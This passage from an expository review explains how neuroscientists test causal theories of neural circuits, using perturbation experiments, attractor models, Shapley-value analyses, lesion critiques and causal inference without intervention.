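Panzeri and colleagues therefore measure how often the experimenter decodes the stimulus correctly from the cells and the animal chooses correctly on the same trial. If each happens on 80% of trials and they are unrelated, both should happen on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials. If the animal depends entirely on those cells and makes full use of their information, it will choose wrongly exactly when the decoding is wrong, so both will be correct on 80% of trials.

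The comparison has to use trials with the same stimulus, because mixing easy and hard trials can by itself make the cells' activity and the animal's choices seem related. Suppose both are always correct on easy trials, and each is independently correct half the time on hard trials. If half the trials are easy, each is correct on 75% of all trials, and both are correct on 62.5%, more than the 56% expected by chance.

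Panzeri and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats used their whiskers to tell textures apart while experimenters recorded from the touch area of the cortex. Both the number of spikes and their precise timing carried intersection information, and timing carried more. No one had yet tested this by intervention. In a different task, mice used their whiskers to locate a pole, and both the rate and the timing of spikes predicted the pole's position and the mouse's choice. Experimenters then used light to make the cells fire as if the whiskers had touched a pole. The mice responded as though a pole were there, and adding realistic timing to the imposed spikes made no difference. In that task, spike timing seems to have carried information that the mice did not use, at least not in addition to rate.

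Intersection information can also be misleading, because cells that copy a signal from the cells the animal relies on will carry the same errors on the same trials. If an experimenter records both groups, the analysis may show that the copying cells add nothing to what the other group already predicts. If the experimenter records only the copying cells, no analysis of the recordings can show that they are copies. Panzeri and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a way to form hypotheses and propose testing them by intervention, in which the experimenter imposes various patterns of activity on the cells and checks whether the animal's choice matches the stimulus that each pattern would normally indicate.

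They also argue that intervention alone is not enough. An animal may respond strongly to an artificial pattern that its brain almost never produces, so an experimenter who ignored this would overestimate how much the pattern matters in normal life. They propose weighting each result by how often the pattern occurs naturally, which requires recordings of the undisturbed brain.

### Why activity and contribution come apart

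Even among cells that an animal does use, the size or shape of a cell's activity may be a poor guide to its contribution. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues studied this in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), using simulations in which they could remove any combination of units. They measured each unit's contribution by its Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share a group's earnings fairly. This value is the average difference a unit makes when it is added to every possible combination of the others. The units' values add up exactly to the network's output.

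The same activity in a unit can contribute different amounts to an output, depending on the activity of other units. Suppose two units, A and B, feed an output equal to tanh(A + B), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and A's activity is 1. If B's activity is 3, adding A first raises the output from 0 to 0.76, but adding A after B raises it only from 0.995 to 0.999, so A's average contribution is 0.38. If B's activity is −1, adding A raises the output by 0.76 in either order, so A's average contribution doubles although its activity is still 1.

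Fakhar and colleagues then trained a network of 36 units to continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. The connections among the units were random, and training adjusted only the weights from the units to the output. Some units' contributions to the output rose and fell with their activity over time, while others' moved in the opposite direction or showed no relation to it. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. The output weights explained part of the mismatch, since a large weight turns a small fluctuation into a large effect. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random starting values.

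A tiny disturbance to a chaotic sequence soon changes everything that follows, so chaos might exaggerate the effect of removing a unit. But Fakhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a second network, which produced regular waves at a requested frequency.

In these networks, every unit feeds the output directly, unlike a brain area that merely copies a decision. A unit's contribution could be defined as its activity multiplied by its output weight, and those contributions would also add up to the output. The Shapley value differs from this product because removing a unit also changes what the remaining units do. Similarly, silencing a brain area changes behaviour both through the area's own output and through its effects on other areas, and the change in behaviour alone does not show how much is due to each.

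## Testing theories of circuit dynamics by pushing the circuit

Most of the experiments on decisions tested whether a push changed an animal's choices, and in which direction. A theory of circuit dynamics describes how a circuit's activity changes from moment to moment. It can also predict how long the response to a push will last and where the activity will settle afterwards, which gives experimenters more chances to show that a false theory is wrong.

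Many of these theories involve attractors, the states to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. A discrete attractor is a single state, like the bottom of a bowl. A continuous attractor is a line or ring of states, like the bottom of a level gutter. A ball pushed up the side of the gutter rolls back down, but a ball pushed along the bottom stays where it stops. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, list two signatures of an attractor besides this return. Activity keeps to a small subset of the possible patterns, and it stays there for a long time without a changing input to hold it in place. This last signature is hard to judge from recordings because they rarely include all of a circuit's input.

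### Memory held inside or supplied from outside

Suppose a group of neurons starts firing at 20 spikes per second after a brief cue and continues for several seconds, as if to remember it. Let x be the firing rate and x′ its rate of change, with

x′ = −ax + input,

where a sets how quickly activity leaks away.

On one theory, a = 0 and the circuit itself holds the memory. The cue supplies an input of 200 for a tenth of a second, which raises x from 0 to 20. When the input stops, x stays at 20 because nothing leaks away.

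In a rival theory, a = 10 per second, so without input x would decay almost to zero within half a second. But another brain area supplies an input that rises from 200 to 400 during the cue and then stays at 200, which exactly replaces the leak of 10 × 20. The trace of x is the same as before. A leaky circuit can produce any smooth trace if its input equals x′ + ax, so recording x alone is not enough to determine a. The false attractors that can come from recording only some of a circuit's cells are an example of this problem.

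Now the experimenter briefly pushes x up by 5. Let d be the difference between the pushed and unpushed firing rates. If the push does not affect the input, the input is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves

d′ = −ad, so d = 5e^(−at).

If the circuit holds the memory itself, *x* stays at 25. If the memory comes from outside, the displacement falls to 1.8 after a tenth of a second and to 0.03 after half a second. The experimenter can measure *a* this way without knowing anything about the input.

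A third possibility is that the circuit has two discrete attractors, at 5 and 20 spikes per second, with a tipping point at 12. Activity pushed from 20 down to 16 would then return to 20, but activity pushed down to 8 would fall to 5.

| Theory | After a small push | After a large push |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous attractor | stays displaced | stays displaced |
| Discrete attractors | returns | may settle in another attractor |
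| Leaky circuit with outside input | returns | returns |

Small pushes therefore cannot separate discrete attractors from outside input.

### The fly's compass

A fruit fly's E-PG neurons have branches that form a ring in the centre of its brain. One stretch of the ring is active at a time, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, recorded the bump as tethered flies flew in front of a virtual scene. The bump followed the fly's heading relative to the scene and persisted when the scene went dark.

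According to the ring attractor theory, neurons on the ring excite their neighbours and inhibit the others, so a bump of activity can sit anywhere on the ring but only one can exist at a time. A rival theory is that another circuit holds the heading and the E-PG neurons only display it. In that case, an artificial bump should disappear when the stimulation ends, and the original one should return.

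Kim and colleagues made the E-PG neurons sensitive to light. When they switched off the scene, they shone a laser on one part of the ring for about a second. As a new bump grew there, the old one faded and vanished. When the laser stopped, the new bump settled at a natural height, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. This is hard to explain if the neurons only display a heading stored elsewhere, or if lingering visual input sustains the bump, since both would favour the old position.

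The bump also drifted gradually around the ring, which suggests that neighbouring neurons excite one another. If the neurons only competed until one group won, they would still produce a single bump, but it should sometimes disappear and reappear somewhere distant.

Kim and colleagues then compared two versions of the ring attractor theory that both fit the bump's ordinary behaviour. In the local version, neurons excite only nearby neurons. In the global version, each neuron's influence varies smoothly around the whole ring. The global version predicts that a narrow input must be stronger to make the bump jump farther, whereas the local version predicts that the required strength is the same for any distance. In the experiment, the laser powers needed for jumps of 90 and 180 degrees did not differ significantly. That result alone is modest evidence, because a small experiment can miss a real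 difference. But the input needed for a jump was also weaker than the global version predicted, and it matched the local version's prediction.

None of this shows that the E-PG neurons hold the heading by themselves. Kim and colleagues think the compass probably includes other cell types, and later work supports them. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that briefly stimulating PEN1 neurons, a different type, also makes the E-PG bump jump. A fly walking steadily in one direction typically turned soon afterwards to compensate, and in 40% of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been. The flies evidently use the compass to steer. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* adds that the fly's wiring matches a ring attractor, whereas nobody has yet been able to measure the corresponding connections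 among mammalian heading cells.

### Planned movements in the mouse

In a common test of short-term memory, a mouse receives a cue to lick left or right but must wait before licking. During the delay, activity in a frontal area called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) ramps up in a way that predicts the direction of the lick. The ramp could be movement along a continuous attractor or a slow approach to a discrete one.

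Inagaki and colleagues (2019) used light to disturb ALM activity during the delay. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, the activity then either returned rapidly to its earlier course or switched to the course for the other direction. This counts against a continuous attractor, which would have left the activity at intermediate values, and against a leaky circuit with a fixed external input, which would always have pulled it back to the same side. The review concludes that ALM has discrete attractors and that an external input drives them during the delay, which would explain why the activity ramps instead of staying constant.

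An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) shows that the answer can depend on where one draws the boundary of the circuit. The activity that distinguished left from right soon recovered when they briefly silenced ALM in one hemisphere, but not when they silenced it in both. Yet after they cut the fibres that join the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan alone. In an intact mouse, then, each hemisphere can hold the plan and restore it in the other. If an experimenter records only the silenced side, the other hemisphere is an outside input, so the recovery is weak evidence that the recorded side has attractors of its own.

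Recovery after silencing is also compatible with theories that do not rely on fixed attractors. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* presents a model in which a loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, corrects errors in a planned movement before it starts. Because the loop corrects only errors that would change the movement, the model predicts that activity will recover selectively after a disturbance, as it did in the licking mice. To distinguish this theory from its rivals, an experimenter would have to check which patterns of activity recover, not just whether the mouse still licks correctly.

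The model also shows how complicated the effects of an intervention can be. To silence the simulated cortex, the modellers excited 60% of its inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds, a standard technique in mice. Many of those inhibitory neurons fired less, because they lost the input they normally got from the excitatory neurons they had suppressed.

How activity and behavior change after silencing can also distinguish the roles of two areas with similar activity. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice had to wait for a varying delay before licking, and activity ramped up in both the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Briefly silencing the cortex paused the ramp, which then resumed from its earlier level, delaying the lick by about as long as the silencing had lasted. Silencing the striatum made the ramp run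 down and resume from the lower level, so the lick came even later. This pattern makes sense if the striatum is part of the network that adds up input over time and the cortex supplies that input. A test that recorded only whether silencing delayed the lick would not have distinguished the two areas.

### Pushing along and across a line attractor

The experiment closest to the worked example concerns aggression. In male mice, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, become more active as a fight escalates and stay active afterwards. A model fitted to their activity had an approximate line attractor, and the position along the line varied with the intensity of the aggression. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hypothalamus produces this persistent activity itself or whether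 it comes from sensory input or another brain area.

Stimulating chosen cells requires holding the mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. But many of the same neurons respond when a mouse *watches* a fight, so Vinograd and colleagues had head-fixed mice watch an aggressive mouse attack an intruder. They fitted a model to each observer's neural activity, and the model had a slow dimension along the line and a fast dimension across it. For each dimension, they picked five neurons that contributed strongly to it. After removing the other mice, they stimulated one set of five with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

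If activity along the line fades with a time constant of 100 seconds, which is within the observed range, e^(−20/100), or about 82%, of each pulse's effect should remain when the next pulse arrives 20 seconds later. Three equal pulses of size 1 should then produce peaks of about 1, 1.8 and 2.5. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% would remain and the peaks would hardly grow.

The effects of pulses to the slow neurons did accumulate. In eight mice, activity rose with each pulse up to the third and did not fall back to its starting level between pulses. Pulses to the fast neurons caused brief responses that faded before the next pulse. In a further test, the experimenters moved the activity along the line by stimulating slow neurons, then pushed it sideways by stimulating fast ones. It returned to its new position on the line, not to its original one. The gutter picture predicts this,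 and a circuit with only one resting state would not do it. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that belonged to neither dimension had neither effect.

The effect of the light pulses also accumulated in slow neurons that the light had not targeted, even when the analysis excluded every cell within 50 micrometres of a target. Stimulating a single slow neuron raised activity in other slow neurons but hardly at all in fast ones. Vinograd and colleagues infer that the slow neurons sustain one another's activity, rather than each staying active through some process of its own. Their simulations suggest that the connections must act unusually slowly, over about 20 seconds, because networks with ordinary fast excitatory connections could not hold activity for long enough.

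They also found that after mice watched a fight, activity faded more slowly in those whose slow neurons influenced one another more strongly (r² = 0.87). The speed at which activity rose was unrelated to this influence, so outside input may drive the rise. Both findings are correlations across only eight mice, and nobody strengthened or weakened the connections to see whether the persistence changed.

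The stimulation experiments are good evidence that the persistence does not depend on a lasting signal from the fight, because the mice that had been fighting were gone. The experiments do not rule out a loop that leaves the hypothalamus and returns. They also do not show that the persistent activity makes a mouse aggressive, since stimulating either set of neurons did not visibly change the head-fixed mice's behaviour. The evidence linking the activity to an aggressive state therefore still comes mainly from recordings.

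Even strong evidence that a circuit is a line attractor leaves much of its wiring undetermined. In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) point out that many different line attractor models can explain how a zebrafish holds its eyes in position. The models differ in the strength of recurrent excitation and inhibition, and so in how activity relaxes after a disturbance. Gonçalves and colleagues disturbed the circuit with pulses of light and measured how its activity relaxed.

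### Signals between single neurons in a worm

Researchers can test predictions about much of the nervous system at once in the worm *C. elegans*. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986, but many combinations of cell properties can produce similar activity, as Kulkarni and Bassett (2024) note in *Towards principles of brain network organization and function*. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the problem of inferring function from structure unsolved and conclude that models need data from targeted perturbations.

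*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) reports how signals travel between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, measured by activating neurons one at a time with light and recording the responses of the others. The measurements disagreed with a model based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells with which they have no synapse. Even an accurate wiring diagram could not have shown these signals. In mutant worms that lack much of this release, some of the responses disappeared.

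The atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did, so it was useful beyond artificial stimulation. However, it maps total effects, and separating direct effects from indirect ones takes further experiments or a model.

### Fitting models to perturbed activity

Researchers can also use perturbations while they fit a model, instead of saving them for a test at the end. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, do this with state-space models, which explain recordings from many neurons by a few hidden variables that change according to a rule. In simplified form, the rule is

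next x = m × g(current x) + Bu + noise.

Here g describes how the circuit behaves without stimulation, u is the stimulation, and B determines which hidden variables the stimulation reaches. The factor m is 0 for a stimulated variable and 1 for any other. A stimulated variable therefore no longer depends on the past, which is how the model represents do(X = x).

Without stimulation, a model can fit the recordings equally well with the wrong hidden variables, such as the sum and difference of the true ones, by adjusting the rule to match. Tolle and colleagues prove that interventions rule out these alternatives if, for every pair of hidden variables, at least one intervention reaches one and not the other. The scheme that gave each of the worm's neurons its own string of 0s and 1s met the same requirement. The model then recovers the true variables, apart from their order, scale and zero point.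 The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise is Gaussian and that the stimulated variables lose their past influences.

To test the method, they simulated three theories of decision-making that can produce indistinguishable activity: a leaky circuit driven by input, a line attractor, and a circuit with two discrete attractors. In the last of these, one hidden variable follows

x′ = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1,

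which has stable states near 1.85 and −1.80 and a tipping point near −0.05. A push from 1.85 down to 0.5 fades, whereas a push down to −0.5 sends x to the other stable state. A linear model trained on perturbed data recovered the first two circuits but merged the two attractors of the third into one. A nonlinear model recovered all three. Perturbations can thus supply information that recordings lack, but they cannot rescue a model that is unable to represent the true dynamics.

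More perturbations and more varied ones both helped. With the two-attractor circuit, the nonlinear model's accuracy about the hidden variables rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped more than varying their timing, probably because pulses of many strengths carry the activity to more places, including both sides of the tipping point, and the model can learn the rule only where the activity has been. Accuracy at reconstructing the recorded activity stayed near its maximum even when the hidden variables were wrong. The model's ability to predict a whole trial from its starting state was a better guide to whether they were right.

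Tolle and colleagues also applied the method to recordings that included electrical stimulation, from the prefrontal cortex of a monkey and from one person with epilepsy. In the monkey, the nonlinear model predicted activity better than the linear one, by the widest margin when forecasting activity after stimulation. For the person with epilepsy, they left one stimulation site out of training. The correlation between predicted and actual responses at that site was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. However, the nearest site used in training was only 3.5 millimetres away, and the test had ten trials.

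Nobody knows the true hidden variables in these brains, so the results show better prediction but don't establish whether the model found the right mechanism. Electrical stimulation also tends to add to a cell's usual input, whereas the proof requires replacing that input. In simulations, the method tolerated some departure from this ideal. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing cells with light or using an electronic clamp may come closer to it.

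## Why an effect of damage or stimulation is not yet an explanation

Vinograd and colleagues knew what a line attractor should do before they stimulated the mice. Many experimenters start without such a specific prediction. They silence or destroy part of the brain, find that some behaviour fails, and conclude that the part produces the behaviour. Critics object that this inference is often wrong. One well-known criticism comes from trying it on a machine that engineers fully understand.

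### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, and written a simulator accurate enough to run video games. In the simulator, Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

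Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games. The transistors whose removal stopped only one game belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore consider it "grossly misleading" to call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor".

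A general-purpose part can easily look specialised. Suppose a transistor carries the 1 in binary addition, and of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs a carry in its start-up code. Removing the transistor would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games, although it would also stop any other program that needs a carry.

The removals were cleaner than any possible in a brain, and the chip cannot start Donkey Kong without certain transistors. The claim that such a transistor is *specialised* for Donkey Kong is a separate theory that does not follow from this result. It predicts that the damaged chip will run every other game, so trying more games could refute it. An experimenter could learn more by giving the damaged chip pairs of numbers to add and seeing which sums come out wrong. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip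 had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. They add that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that uses only one function of an animal's brain.

Passive observation also did badly in the study, so the results are not a reason to go back to it. Five transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none was directly involved in setting that brightness. While the chip was starting the game Pitfall, Granger causality failed to detect the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers, which hold other numbers in use.

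In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. All the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards, so she concludes that a computer needs its video card to display properly. She is right, and her finding would be useful for repairing computers, but she still doesn't know how the card turns numbers into a picture.

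### Effects on other areas

Damage to one part of a neural system can also disrupt a second part that performs the function being studied. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found this by comparing brief and permanent interventions on the same brain areas.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Their laboratory had already shown that rats can still perform this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers silenced a small part of motor cortex in five trained rats with the drug muscimol, all five performed badly, even the one that received the weakest dose. They later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days afterwards it performed as well as it had before the damage. In another five rats, exciting motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill,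 although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

The researchers could investigate the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuit is much better understood. An area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days after losing Nif. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes. They sounded like young birds just starting to learn, or like adults without HVC. Leakage into HVC probably doesn't explain this, because the same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact.

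Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and recovered over the next few hours. Some of the birds' first songs were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

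HVC could recover from the loss of Nif without learning anything. Suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 10, and it gets 8 from the previous neuron in a chain and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, the neuron stays silent and the song breaks off. If its threshold then falls to 7, it fires again at the right moment, because the chain already contained the order of the song. Otchy and colleagues simulated such a chain. The simulation predicted that songs would temporarily slow down and end early after the loss of Nif, and the birds' songs did both. The researchers could not exclude other mechanisms.

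An area is *permissive* for a behaviour if other circuits need its activity to work properly but get no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it does supply such information. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, illustrate the difference with a car. Fuel is permissive, because a car won't run without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so to tell them apart an experimenter also has to try increasing each one.

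Brief and permanent interventions may also differ in their effects because the brain finds a substitute for the lost area. Anderson and Sternberg cite Otchy and colleagues when they warn that an area may contribute to a behaviour even if animals can still perform it after a lesion there. For the finches, the explanation Otchy and colleagues give is more convincing than substitution. The birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing until the second day, and then sang their own individual songs, which another area could hardly have learned without practice. The same explanation is less certain for the rats, because nobody had mapped the circuits that perform the skill. The term "permissive" applies only to the behaviour tested, because rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task and Nif helps young finches learn to imitate song.

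### Parts that cover for each other

Silencing can also hide a part's role. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and either is enough to produce an output of 1. Silencing one leaves the output unchanged because the other still produces it. An experimenter who silenced one unit at a time would therefore assign each a contribution of 0, even though silencing both would abolish the output.

The Shapley value, the measure of contribution that Fakhar and colleagues used, avoids this error by averaging what A adds without B and what it adds with B. If v is the output with the units listed, A's value is

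½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

B's value is also ½. But if the network needs *both* units to produce any output, each unit's value is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is still ½. The Shapley value therefore divides the credit fairly but doesn't show whether one unit can replace the other or both are needed.

| | Either unit is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
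| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The last row uses an interaction measure from *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022). It takes what the pair contributes together and subtracts what each unit contributes when the other is missing. A negative result means the units' contributions overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than separately.

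The control of eye movements resembles the first column. According to *Methods matter*, electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, an area of the cortex, or the superior colliculus makes an animal's eyes jump. Permanent damage to either one causes only temporary difficulty in moving the eyes, but damage to both causes lasting difficulty. Klink and colleagues describe a similar result for the fibres that join the two hemispheres. Cutting the largest bundle had surprisingly little effect on the correlation between activity in a monkey's two hemispheres, but cutting a much smaller bundle as well reduced the correlation drastically.

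Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for such effects in an artificial network of 19 units that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They first removed every unit and every connection, one at a time. Removing the connection from unit 0 back to itself did the most damage, but removing unit 0 along with that connection and its ten others did no harm.

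Unit 0 represented the decision to do nothing. One input excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting the self-connection let the input drive unit 0 so strongly that the network kept choosing to do nothing. Cutting the connection from that input as well restored the score. Neuroscientists know this pattern from cats and people as the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly or fully reverses the harm done by a first. In this network the effect came from the wiring alone, because nothing could adapt after the damage.

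Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values for the 19 units of a game-playing network by sampling 1,000 orders of removal, since the units can be present or absent in 524,288 combinations. Unit 0 ranked as the most important, even though the network played just as well without it. Both results can be true because a Shapley value averages the effect of removing a unit over many damaged versions of the network, whereas removing only that unit measures its effect on the intact network. Neither result explains how the network plays. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the explanation by following the activity of a few units during the game, and they acknowledge that Shapley values do not reveal mechanisms.

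Living brains can also adapt after damage, as in the dispute over area LIP, where monkeys overcame a bias within a few hundred trials. Adaptation can be immediate or take months. In a hippocampal experiment described in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, using light to silence 6% of the cells in one region immediately activated other cells that had been quiet. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a finch's song circuit. The song was badly disrupted for about two months, then recovered without them. Testing the birds only in the first week would have led to a very different conclusion from testing them only after three months.

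### Activity that would not occur naturally

Stimulation can show that cells are able to produce a behaviour without showing that they ever do so naturally. Suppose a group of cells never fires more than 40 times a second in normal life, and the cells they signal to, which move a leg, respond only when the first group fires at least 100 times a second. An experimenter who drives the first group at 150 times a second will see the leg move every time, but those cells never move the leg without stimulation. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, warn of a related problem with unnatural tasks, which may evoke activity that the animal never uses outside the laboratory.

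How much this matters depends on the theory. If the theory says that the first group has no connection to the leg at all, even very unnatural stimulation that moves the leg refutes it. If the theory is about what the cells normally do, the experimenter needs to test a series of doses that covers their natural range. In the example, the leg would stay still at 20 and 40 spikes a second, which would reveal the problem. Comparing stimulation with a natural stimulus also helps, as when Newsome and colleagues compared the current in area MT with real motion.

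Even weak stimulation can do harm. Light too weak to move a resting animal still disrupted the rats' lever pressing. Silencing cells can also be unnatural, if they are never normally all quiet at once.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" can mean

Neuroscientists often describe a group of cells as "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. They usually mean that silencing the cells stopped the behaviour and activating them produced it. The words are stronger in logic, where "necessary" means that the behaviour could never occur without the cells, and "sufficient" means that it would occur whenever they fired, whatever else was true. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study* points out that a brainstem structure cannot be sufficient for a mouse's cries in this sense, because the mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs.

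Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that borrowing this phrase from logic causes frequent confusion, especially in neuroscience, and prefer "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient for a process thinks the gene would work in a test tube of water. Anderson and Sternberg are right that changing the words would settle little, but some of the difficulties are not about wording.

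Silencing a population of neurons and exciting it may change behavior through different cells. Suppose 50 cells in a population trigger attacks and 50 others only keep the animal alert enough to attack. Silencing all 100 prevents attacks and exciting all 100 causes them, but no cell does both jobs. Anderson and Sternberg accept this possibility and recommend saying that the cells are necessary and sufficient "as a population". The problem arises even with a fruit fly's single pair of feeding neurons, because activating one of them may be enough to start feeding, while preventing feeding may require silencing both.

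The effect of damage or stimulation also depends on the state of the rest of the brain. One example from The Transmitter is neuromodulators, chemicals that can drastically change how a circuit works. Activating an area might produce a behaviour only when a downstream circuit contains the right neuromodulators, and an experimenter who never measured them would not know that the effect depended on them.

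*Lost in translation* uses a more accurate term from philosophy for such parts, INUS conditions. An INUS condition is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of factors that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. For example, the frontal eye field, the brainstem and the eye muscles might together be enough for a voluntary eye movement. The frontal eye field is a necessary part of that set, but the set itself is unnecessary because another set, with the superior colliculus instead of the frontal eye field, would also produce the movement.

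In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin accepts that tests of necessity and sufficiency are legitimate and powerful, but denies that passing them explains a behaviour. In his view, an experimenter who triggers a behaviour has reproduced it in one particular setting, and the conditions that produce it in nature may be different.

Anderson and Sternberg describe such tests as "a critical first step, not a solution". Their example is the body's daily clock. For years, researchers studied genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but did not drive it. Konopka and Benzer then used genetics to find the *per* gene, which is central to the clock. Researchers still did not know how the clock kept time, but they now knew which of the many daily rhythms in a cell to study.

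### Choosing a better experiment

Researchers usually try to rule out nonspecific effects with a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one area impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. If the first operation had only made the animal tired or clumsy, it should have impaired both tasks. This is useful, but if disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the result would be a perfect double dissociation, and it would still be wrong to conclude that each transistor was specialised for its game. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that a double dissociation relies on damaging one part at a time, so it can miss redundancy and Sprague effects.

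Using several methods helps only if they are likely to go wrong in different ways. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off in all silencing methods. A larger intervention may spread into neighbouring areas and exaggerate the deficit, while a smaller one may spare enough of the target to support the behaviour. Combining a large and a small intervention is therefore more informative than repeating either. But in the rats, muscimol and light gave similar results that overstated the role of motor cortex, probably because both methods suddenly changed the input to other areas. The permanent lesion was a better check because those areas had time to recover.

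Krakauer and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse a behaviour in detail before they study the neurons behind it. They discuss mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that these neurons let the monkey understand what the other is doing. But according to Krakauer and colleagues, the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. Without such a test, silencing the neurons could not show whether the monkey had lost its understanding.

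A closer look at behaviour can also reveal a deficit that an average score hides. Neuro4ML, a teaching site, describes an experiment in which Lopes and colleagues destroyed motor cortex in some rats and then trained them, along with undamaged rats, to cross a row of steps. The two groups did equally well, even after the experimenters made more and more of the steps unstable. They differed only when they first met an unstable step. Undamaged rats investigated it or adjusted their movements, whereas rats without motor cortex stopped moving for several seconds. This suggests that motor cortex helps rats deal with unexpected events.

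Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behavioural work provides understanding, whereas neural interventions test causality. This division is a little too neat, since Hodgkin and Huxley built their equations from the results of interventions. They still had to think of the gates themselves, because an intervention tests a theory but does not supply one. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about their chip, which they think would be fairly easy to test for anyone who had already guessed the right structure. A researcher who suspected that some transistors formed an adder could predict which sums would go wrong without each of them, then remove a few to check the guess.

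## Whether causal theories can be tested without intervening

Doctors accept that smoking causes lung cancer although nobody has assigned people at random to smoke, and astronomers explain galaxy collisions that they could never arrange. If these theories have passed rigorous tests, it is too strong to conclude from the argument for intervention that researchers rigorously test a causal theory only when they perturb the system.

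### Snow and the cholera epidemic

In *Intervention and Experiment*, the philosopher Mikhalevich argues that researchers can discover causes without intervening and that intervening doesn't by itself give better evidence. A central example is the physician John Snow, who traced cholera in 19th-century London to contaminated water. By mapping the affected households, Snow traced cases to a shared well in one investigation and to a company that supplied contaminated water in another. A house's water supply did not depend on its residents' social class, so Londoners were in effect divided at random into those who drank contaminated water and those who did not.

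Mikhalevich argues that Snow would have got the same results if he had deliberately piped contaminated water to randomly chosen houses. Anyone who would accept that experiment as proof of a cause should therefore accept what Snow actually did. Both cases have what Mikhalevich calls control, which means isolating the thing under study from possible confounders. A researcher can achieve control by acting on the system, by finding circumstances that happen to provide it, or by analysing the data.

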